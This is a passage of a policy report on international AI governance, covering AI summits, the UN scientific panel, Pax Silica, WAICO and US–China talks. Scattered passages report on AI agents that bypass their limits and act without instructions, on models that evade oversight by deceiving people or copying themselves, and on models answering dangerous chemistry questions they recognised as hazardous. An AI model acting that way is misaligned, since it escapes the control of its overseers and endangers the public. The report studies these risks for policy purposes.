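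Secrecy could leave European regulators to judge the model without the best evidence of its hacking ability. European and Californian laws require a developer to document or publish how it assesses risk, but if the NSA shares a classified assessment of the model with the company, the company may be unable to pass it on to the AI Office.

Other disagreements are mostly about words. English separates safety from security, but the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so a translator can use either word for the same Chinese policy. The EU writes of "systemic risk" and California of "catastrophic risk", but both terms cover biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security" was partly a matter of presentation, because most of the institute's technical work continued, but it was a substantive change for anyone who wanted the institute to study bias. The American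 switch to "super intelligence" has changed little so far beyond terminology. Trump's order gave officials 60 days to propose a definition, which would matter if Congress or an agency later used it to decide which models a rule covers.

### Cyber and biological misuse

Officials in all six jurisdictions have at least acknowledged the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Biological misuse is almost as widely recognised, and appears in CAISI's agreements, the White House accord, California's law, the European code of practice, the British institute's programme and China's governance framework. The main exception is the American executive order, whose benchmark measures only cyber capability. India's guidelines refer more generally to malicious use and national security, and South Korea's law leaves developers to identify the risks.

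This overlap exists because no government gains from a private group making a pathogen or shutting down hospitals, and rules against these acts threaten neither the Communist Party's control of speech nor American free expression. But governments do gain from their own cyber capabilities, so they have more reason to keep the results of cyber tests secret than to share them.

Loss of control is becoming another common subject. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without instructions and bypass their limits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before work resumes, and notifying the government. The European code and the Chinese framework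 also address loss of control, and Europe and California impose binding duties that cover it. California's law treats a model evading its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk, and it requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

Governments can agree on a danger without having a common test for it. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. The best answered roughly 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models to pass. A foreign institute would therefore need permission to use the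 test, and a regulator who accepted the results without running it would have to trust the Americans' scoring.

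## Summits and the United Nations

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed the declaration. In February 2026, both endorsed another declaration in New Delhi. It had three times as many backers and did not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

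Neither text is binding, but governments still negotiate the wording because they can quote it later to defend a law, ask for money or criticise a rival. Successive drafts also show which priorities a government insists on and which it will drop to get another country to sign.

### Four declarations

The host of a summit usually writes the first draft of the declaration, and other governments then ask for changes. There is no vote, so a government that dislikes the result can only decline to endorse it. The host therefore has the most influence over the subject, but a government whose refusal would embarrass the host can get a lot of the text removed.

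Britain wanted the Bletchley summit to deal with frontier models. The signatories of its declaration singled out cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, and acknowledged that developers might lose control of models that do not follow human intentions. They promised to study these risks together and to write their own national policies. On access, they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity but did not mention chips.

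At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that set out innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more specific statement. The ministers were concerned about models that could help private groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also agreed to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), separately promised to publish safety policies.

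France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. In the Paris statement, governments praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the earlier voluntary commitments, but they set no thresholds. They wrote more about digital divides, jobs, energy use, market concentration and the integrity of information.

| Summit | Risks named | Promise about access | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
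| Bletchley, 2023 | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | Support for capacity-building in general terms | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight | Inclusion and narrower digital divides | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, 2025 | Information integrity, market concentration, energy use, effects on work | A platform for public-interest AI and narrower digital divides | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States and Britain |
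| New Delhi, 2026 | None by name; "potential security aspects" | A voluntary charter, which governments "take note of" | 86 countries and two organisations at first, later more, including the United States, Britain and China |

None of the four is legally binding. A government that ignored one would not lose any money, though other governments might complain.

### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

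The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

The United States published no detailed objection to the Paris text. Vice-President Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and told other governments not to rely on technology from authoritarian states. A year later, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". But the Paris text contained little about safety, so the more likely obstacles were its language on inclusion, sustainability and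 international governance, which the new administration also disliked in domestic policy.

The refusals show that signing a non-binding text can still create political problems for a government. If American officials had signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, European regulators and domestic opponents would have quoted it back at them.

### New Delhi: growth, access and ten uses of "voluntary"

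India's declaration begins with access to AI resources, then turns to economic growth and then to security, for which it recommends voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Governments promise to respect national sovereignty, and the only thing they say they "remain committed" to is advancing their "shared aspirations".

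The declaration had 88 endorsers at adoption, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). Two were organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural development. Millennium Post's *AI for All* lists them alongside the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Iran, and reports that about 118 countries took part in the summit. About 30 countries therefore attended without endorsing the text at first. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* later gave 91 endorsements, and the Indian ministry's list has since reached 92.

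The American delegation could endorse the declaration without giving anything up because it contains no governance measures. In the same week, on the last scheduled day of the summit, Kratsios told delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Britain's change of position is harder to explain. It gave the lack of detail on national security as one reason for refusing the Paris text, yet a year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which has even less on the subject. British ministers may have wanted good relations with India, or decided that another refusal would achieve little. They may also have been following Washington on both occasions.

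### A charter without chips

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the part of the declaration that comes closest to promising compute. It is meant to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support local innovation and strengthen countries' AI industries. Endorsers of the declaration "take note of" the charter as a voluntary and non-binding framework. At the United Nations, "take note of" formally means neither approval nor disapproval, and diplomats use it in much the same way elsewhere.

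The declaration specifies no amount, supplier or date for providing compute, so it is not a commitment to supply any. Governments also agreed to pursue the Charter's aims "while respecting national laws". Export controls are national laws, so a supplier state can refuse a licence for chips without contradicting anything it endorsed.

The United States has since restricted foreign access to AI models and chips on a large scale. Four months after the New Delhi summit, it cut off foreign users from two American models. In November it began requiring licences for most sales of advanced chips to five countries. Three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, had endorsed the declaration, but the declaration gave them no grounds for complaint.

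The Charter has also had little visible effect on later negotiations. Access for developing countries was a main theme in Geneva in July, and technology ministers of the G20 group of large economies discussed access to AI models in September. Neither the condensed Geneva summary nor the ministers' statement mentions the Charter. Business Standard reports that investors at New Delhi promised more than $250 billion for AI infrastructure, far more than any public offer of compute to poorer countries. Investors choose sites based on expected returns rather than the principle of democratic diffusion.

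### Joint tests under a new name

Governments founded safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the institutes kept working together as the summit declarations grew vaguer. Their network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers led a trial on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to learn why institutes testing the same model can get different results.

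The next exercise, which the network reported in 2025, covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The testers translated thousands of prompts about crime, privacy and other harms, then compared how well each model's safeguards worked. Protection varied between languages. The reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers also varied, so human reviewers still had to check them. A third exercise, in July 2025, examined whether agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could hack computer systems.

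In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes methods and leaves open what governments should do with the results, which suits an American administration that opposes global rules but wants good measurements.

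That division of labour is probably the main reason the work continued. Two institutes can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability while their governments disagree about whether a high score should stop its release. Neither gains by abandoning a shared method, as in the earlier example of two states choosing a common reporting format. The institutes also need each other's skills. Kenyan testers can judge answers in Kiswahili, while British and American testers have more experience with cyberattacks.

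The models in the first two exercises were also easy to obtain because their developers had published the weights. Joint tests of closed models before release would require companies, and sometimes the American government, to trust a dozen foreign testers. Britain and the United States have shared such work with each other, and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that their technical relationship continued after the change of names. The full network has not received the same access.

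Ministers at the Seoul summit promised to set thresholds for severe risk, but neither they nor the institutes have done so. Better tests cannot settle where a threshold should be, because that is a political decision about how much danger to accept.

### The G7 and its code of conduct

In May 2026 officials updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, which had produced the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The new version draws on additional data sources and encourages companies to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents. Yet Tanner and colleagues point out that when G7 leaders met at Évian in June, none of their texts mentioned the process. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others joined the leaders for a working lunch.

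The leaders were more specific about children, calling for age-appropriate AI systems and joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The UN Innovation Network's condensed version of the Geneva summary also lists child protection among the four areas of agreement. This is consistent with Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), in which an American State Department official saw value in international work on that kind of harm. Few governments have an industry or a strategic interest to protect here, so such commitments survive negotiation better than limits on frontier training.

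### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and no country demanded a vote on the resolution. The United States was willing to vote alone that day. It cast the only vote against a different text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

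By February 2026 the American position had hardened. When the Secretary-General presented 40 experts for appointment, the American delegate requested a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

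Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Allies therefore do not always follow their main supplier of chips, though none of these governments had to choose between supporting the panel and receiving its next shipment of hardware.

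Both countries that voted against the panel endorsed the New Delhi declaration later that month. The institution involved mattered to American officials at least as much as the subject. They accepted a text on access to AI that India had written and nobody would supervise, but opposed a UN-appointed research body that had no regulatory powers.

China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while Britain asked the members to publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements, because governments would use the reports only if they trusted the panel's independence. In July 2026 five researchers argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the first report had not established the panel's independence.

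### What the panel reported

The panel's preliminary report appeared a week before the Geneva meeting. It covers the national shares of computing power discussed earlier, as well as science, the economy, security, human rights, child safety and the management of AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever a user says.

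The report contains no recommendations because the panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, thought that recommending policies would politicise its evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept or ignore. The panel warns that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may find it too late to act, but it cannot tell them when to act without making recommendations.

The experts traced the divide in access between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, which depends on engineers and competent public bodies as well as chips and other infrastructure. On this view, a data centre run entirely by a foreign company would do little to close the divide.

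### How the Geneva consultation produced its ranking

Capacity-building ranked first only among governments in the more than 1,500 submissions received before the Global Dialogue of 6–7 July. On the form, reproduced in the OECD's submission, respondents could choose up to four themes for urgent action from seven set by the General Assembly, but were not asked to rank them. The organisers apparently ranked the themes by how many respondents in each group chose them, although ITU's press release does not explain the calculation or give percentages.

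A ranking made this way does not show how far apart the themes were. If 90 of 100 governments tick capacity-building and 88 tick safety, capacity-building ranks first, just as it would if only 30 ticked safety. The ranking also does not show how important each theme is to a government, because a theme that the government considers vital counts the same as one it added to fill the fourth space.

The consultation is therefore fair evidence that governments mention capacity-building more often than companies and campaigners do, but weak evidence that governments would trade safety for it. It also does not show that people in poorer countries care less about AI's dangers. The Global South Alliance (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, told the organisers that a critical outcome would be agreement on "AI red lines", meaning uses that every country treats as unacceptable.

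### Two days in Geneva

More than 3,000 people and over 60 ministers attended, according to CADE. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, puts the number of participants above 4,200. Sessions covered the opportunities of AI, divides between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The two chairs wrote a summary in place of a negotiated declaration, so no government had to accept its wording.

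The United States, which had called the Dialogue overreach five months earlier, sent a working-level delegation. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. Her presence did not amount to support for the Dialogue, but it let the US government state its view on record to countries that might otherwise have heard mainly from China and the EU. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, emphasised independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

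The written statements show how a group position can leave out points that members make individually. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. Uruguay, which had spoken for the same bloc in the February vote, mentioned human rights in its national statement. The bloc has more than 130 member governments, and its statement can include only what all of them will accept. Poverty or dependence cannot fully explain the omission, because Japan's statement did not refer to human rights either.

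The organisers wanted the final panel, "Dialogue of Dialogues", to connect the UN's discussions with those in other forums. Its speakers came from a government, the UN, a campaign group and a research institute. Namibia's minister hoped that by May 2027 countries would have a flexible model for national AI laws and more trained regulators. Gaia Marcus, of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, wanted the views of affected people to feed into decisions, not just consultations, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

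Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gave the clearest argument for treating access and safety together. He said the company that makes a frontier model decides what to release, and its home country decides what foreigners may use. Other countries still bear the risks if control fails. He thought most of the danger came from making models more capable, and most of the benefit from putting existing abilities to use. If he is right, a government could consistently support restraint in developing frontier models and wide access to older ones. But a state that depends on foreign models needs the consent of both the company and its home country.

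At the end of the panel, each speaker named something to carry forward to New York, such as equity, urgency or optimism. Guy Ryder, a UN under-secretary-general, did not expect a full agreement on governance by then. Experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe were similarly divided. Some saw the first real chance for poorer governments to shape AI rules, while others saw an abstract discussion without a clear next step.

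### Who would pay for compute in poorer countries

EJIL: Talk! identifies access to technology as the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, because development is already part of the UN's job. The largest proposal is a Global Fund on AI. A UN advisory body recommended such a fund in 2024, and at the New Delhi summit Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for $3 billion in voluntary contributions to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.

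Even if donors gave the full amount and the UN spent all of it on hardware, the effect would be modest. At $35,000 per chip, the price estimated earlier for a large American cluster, the sum would buy:

3,000,000,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 86,000 chips

That is fewer than the EU plans for a single gigafactory. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the chips would come to about 640 each. In the earlier example, 2,400 chips could serve half a million public employees with a mid-sized open-weight model, so 640 could serve about 130,000. That would be a useful public service for a small country, but it would not give any member frontier capability. The fund would still have to pay for electricity, buildings, repairs and staff, and the chips would need American export licences for some destinations.

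Development banks prefer to use public money to attract private investment. A speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank recommended "blended finance", in which a public lender takes on part of the risk so that private investors will fund infrastructure they would otherwise avoid. This can pay for far more than a grant fund of the same size, but it works best where customers can eventually pay. The poorest users may still go without access, and the investors will usually own the machines.

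So far, the UN has mostly supplied knowledge. Officials in Geneva presented a catalogue of 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body, and software tools and research papers far outnumbered training programmes. This work has value, since a ministry with no engineers may well need training before it needs chips, but it does not meet governments' request for high-performance computing in the Dialogue's terms of reference.

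### Participation bought with content, or trust for later

Critics of broad declarations can point to the table above, which shows that between Bletchley and New Delhi the number of endorsers tripled and the declarations stopped naming dangers. If each additional signature requires removing something from the text, a declaration that every country can sign will contain almost nothing.

However, the number of participants does not fully explain why the summit texts became weaker. The Bletchley declaration named catastrophic harm even though China, India, Kenya and the United States all supported it. The Paris statement was weaker on dangerous models than Seoul's and still lost two important signatories. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of participants changed less than the politics of a few governments, above all that of the United States. By 2026, a host had to leave out international oversight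 to include the United States and put access first to win wide support from developing countries, and India did both. The texts became weaker because these two demands left little common ground. A smaller meeting that included the same US government would probably have done no better on oversight.

Defenders of broad texts reply that governments need to meet before they can make commitments. The best precedent is the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate but set no limits on the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to binding cuts. The convention had created a regular meeting and a procedure for adding stricter rules, and substitutes for the chemicals were becoming available.

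Some of the early AI work did have lasting results. Governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety and chose Bengio to lead it, and he now co-chairs the UN panel. Experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report thought the two scientific reports were bringing different forums closer to agreement on which risks matter. They also credited the panel with extending the UN's debate beyond capacity-building to safety and security. The institutes' joint tests are another lasting result.

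The summits have not led to firmer promises. The Seoul thresholds lapsed, no supplier has attached a figure to its commitments under the New Delhi Charter, and none of the declarations has a procedure like the Vienna Convention's for turning a general aim into a binding rule. The Montreal Protocol came only two years after the Vienna Convention, whereas three years have passed since the Bletchley summit. The trust-based interpretation therefore holds for science and measurement, where people meet repeatedly and produce something each time, but the evidence so far favours the critics on political commitments.

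### The G20 in December and the meetings of 2027

The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and has used the position to promote its approach to AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said the US would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. On 2 September the ministers agreed to the Carolina Principles. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the endorsement was unanimous and included China and Russia.

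Negotiation softened the American position as well. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) never mentions AI by name and does not ban new regulatory bodies, although Business Standard presents it as a call to avoid them. Ministers agreed to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", to limit new regulation to gaps in those rules, and to weigh what would be lost by delaying a useful technology. The EU can argue that its AI Act fills a gap, and China can say the same of its chatbot rules, so each can keep its own laws.

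The G20's (2026) separate ministerial statement encourages members to promote access to "secure and trustworthy AI models". It lists high-performance computing among the conditions for using AI in public services but contains no offer to provide it. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, who had cut off foreign users of two models in June, announced the agreement and said he saw no reason to ease the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

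G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting the principles at their December summit, at President Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who say that Washington has removed most of the substance from the rest of the agenda. If so, the meeting between Trump and Xi may matter more for AI than anything the full group adopts.

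Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The UN's second Dialogue will take place in New York in May, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue and the panel. Before the Dialogue, the panel will publish briefs on child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance measures, as well as another annual report to inform the discussions.

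The General Assembly will have to decide whether to hold a third Dialogue. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. An extension would probably win a majority easily, since 117 countries voted for the panel and no country has a veto in the Assembly. Getting the United States to take a larger part would be harder. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened doubted that the Assembly could achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

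## Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization and the US–China talks

The United States and China each lead a group of countries that cooperate on AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks with each other. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has the broader aim of promoting development and global governance. Neither group is known to have promised its members chips, which governments with little compute might hope to get by joining.

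### Who joined Pax Silica

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank. The group had 24 signatories after its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026:

- **At the launch:** Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.
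- **Between the two summits:** Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.
- **Around the June summit:** Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama.

Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Other counts differ slightly. ITIF gives 25 signatories by August, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

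The declaration creates no legal duties, and Singapore's digital ministry called it "non-binding" when it signed (MDDI, 2025). Its signatories hope to cooperate on everything from mines and power plants to chips, data centres and models. They do not name China, but Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026) interpret the initiative as a response to Chinese dominance, especially in minerals. China mined 69.2% of the world's rare earths in 2024, compared with 11.5% for the United States. The United States can restrict other countries' access to chips, but it needs their help to find minerals whose supply China cannot cut off.

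Bean describes Pax Silica's structure as hub-and-spoke, with one general declaration and separate agreements between the United States and each partner. The Netherlands has ASML, the Emirates have money and energy, and Kazakhstan has minerals. This structure is flexible, but it means each partner bargains on its own with the United States.

At the June summit the United States and 34 other countries signed a second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A country can sign one without the other. Bahrain signed the joint statement but is not among the 24, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The signatories of the joint statement support "pro-innovation regulation" and intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute". MLex's *US publishes list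 of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. However, the text never mentions strict regulation, and a government could sign it and keep binding rules that it considers good for investment.

### What members receive

The public money is modest. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, as Tanner and colleagues describe, using funds that Congress had originally provided under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The three together cannot exceed $150 million, half of the AI budget of the mid-sized country in the earlier example. (Bean writes that the administration asked Congress for $50 billion, a thousand times the largest award, which is probably a slip.)

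The money will pay for a digital system that records who is shipping semiconductors, AI equipment and minerals, and where the goods came from, so that customs officers can clear trusted shipments faster. None of it is for buying chips. The system starts as a pilot in Panama's ports and could later expand to other countries. Bean notes that the same data could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Washington might therefore benefit as much as the shippers.

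Private investment could be much larger. Bean mentions a proposed fund with SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, and a training scheme with Stanford University. After the June summit, he saw few tangible results and thought the group needed some firm investments by its first anniversary in December.

The Philippines has proposed the first physical site, a 4,000-acre centre for advanced electronics in the Luzon Economic Corridor. Its government had not signed the framework agreement by mid-November but expected to before the end of the year, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Opponents say the project could displace farming and fishing communities. In May Joshua Bingcang, the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site, said the Americans had asked for the zone to operate under US law and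 that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said he had wanted legal certainty for investors and denied seeking diplomatic immunity for American staff.

Membership of Pax Silica does not protect a country from export controls. Singapore, a member from the start, signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other members on 15 November. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, the ten governments called the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and reaffirmed the importance of cooperating on enforcement. On 16 November the United States included Singapore in its new licence rule for advanced chips.

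The EU's governments approved joining Pax Silica only after American reassurances, and eastern members in particular wanted guarantees about AI chip supplies, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, which cites the news site Euractiv. Poland and some of its neighbours had been in the less favoured group under the AI Diffusion rule, so their caution is understandable. Experts at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe said many signatories also wanted to know whether they could count on American frontier models after the withdrawal of Fable 5.

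Pablo Chavez of CNAS objects that the United States has demanded coordinated export controls from its partners while selling H200 chips to China. CEPA quotes his summary: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The November rule weakens this criticism slightly by tightening American policy towards China, but it also burdened a partner.

### What the World AI Cooperation Organization offers

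China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the same conference, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for more computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation, help for developing countries and joint work on safety. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to Gokce (2026) in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*.

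The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). That makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened a week later thought the organisation had few African members and no Western ones. The ten African members are a small share of the continent's countries but more than a third of the founders.

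The organisation's stated purposes are very general. It will promote international cooperation and global governance, and help AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Since July, nine more countries have become founding members and China has ratified the agreement, but neither step adds services. The official summaries mention no budget, computing centre or shared model.

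China's most specific offer came from Xi Jinping the day after the signing. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get about 37. That could make a difference to a ministry with no AI specialists, but it would hardly change a country's supply of engineers.

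China's planning agency released a separate plan for international cooperation at the same conference. It covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many of its chips for large data centres. A foreign government that bought one would have computing hardware even if the United States refused to sell to it, but would depend on Huawei for repairs and replacements. The purchase would be an ordinary commercial one, and nothing published suggests that WAICO members would pay less.

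Open-weight models have probably done more for countries with little compute than any of these initiatives. Experts at the Brookings meeting suggested that China had helped mainly by releasing models, and less through diplomatic promises. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so a country does not need to join WAICO to benefit. Membership could matter more if China adopts its draft export rules for large models, because officials could then approve licences for friendly countries first. However, the ministry has promised automatic licences for new open releases.

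### What each group asks on safety

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations and separate bilateral deals | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |
| Help on offer | Joint projects, investment and faster customs clearance | Cooperation through the organisation; training places from China |
| Compute | An intention to expand access, without amounts | None in the official summaries |
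| Main safety concern | Theft, illicit transfer and misuse of technology | AI that is beneficial, safe and fair |
| Model tests that members must carry out | None | None in the official summaries |

Members of Pax Silica can meet every expectation in its texts without testing any AI models. The San Francisco Declaration covers who obtains technology and who controls ports, networks and power supplies. Its signatories mentioned "misuse" and proposed a working group on security and resilience, which could one day address dangerous models. For now, the safeguards members have developed concern hardware. In February, the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a framework for showing that it meets Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News.

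WAICO's purposes cover safety in a broader sense, but so vaguely that members can interpret them as they like. In his July speech, Xi called for greater awareness of risks and for AI to stay under human control. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security and to putting one country's security above others', a clear reference to American export controls. Xi therefore sees unrestricted trade in AI technology as part of making AI safe, while Washington sees restrictions on that trade the same way.

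### Countries in both groups, and the charge that they harden blocs

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a country in both groups, which it joined within three weeks. Its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, also signed the AI Opportunity statement, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Kazakhstan has also agreed with the United States on an economic zone for minerals. Singapore may be in both groups too. Some lists count it as a WAICO member, but news reports of the July signing, which name only some of the founders, do not mention it.

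Several other countries have reasons to deal with both sides. Indonesia is a founder of WAICO, and Bean says the American customs system could extend to it in a second phase. Brazil, another founder, was a partner country at the G7 summit in June. An American envoy invited Bangladesh to join Pax Silica in August. India belongs to Pax Silica but has also argued for wide access to AI in forums that include China.

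Experts at the Brookings meeting worried that the two groups together would encourage governments to see AI policy as a choice between Washington and Beijing. The State Department says that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others" (quoted in Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). Helberg, however, presented it to the Financial Times as an alternative to China's foreign infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative. He also dismissed the "digital sovereignty" in the UN's Global Digital Compact as a path to "synchronized mediocrity".

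The membership lists alone do not show a divide between Pax Silica and WAICO. Neither group is known to forbid its members to join the other, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. The evidence of a divide is stronger in hardware, where American licence conditions already discourage buyers from working with China. The Emirates accepted such limits before Pax Silica existed. If the San Francisco working groups agree common rules on which suppliers a member may use, a country with Huawei equipment in its data centres may have to choose. WAICO has nothing comparable so far, largely because China is trying to sell to countries that also buy American chips.

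The two groups therefore reflect a division that export controls had already created, and Pax Silica could deepen it. A good test would be whether either Kazakhstan or Indonesia finds it harder to obtain American chips after joining WAICO. Indonesia's new licence requirement is not conclusive evidence, because Singapore and Thailand face the same requirement.

### From Geneva to the incident channel

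The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about restrictions on their industry. Some Americans left dissatisfied because China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries' experts. A few months later, the United States hosted the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes without inviting China.

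Interest in US–China talks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. Geopolitechs gives two reasons why Washington might want China involved. If the United States checked its own models before release and China did not, the checks would slow only American developers. And if the United States kept Mythos-class models away from criminals, the criminals could turn to a Chinese model with the same abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and similar groups.

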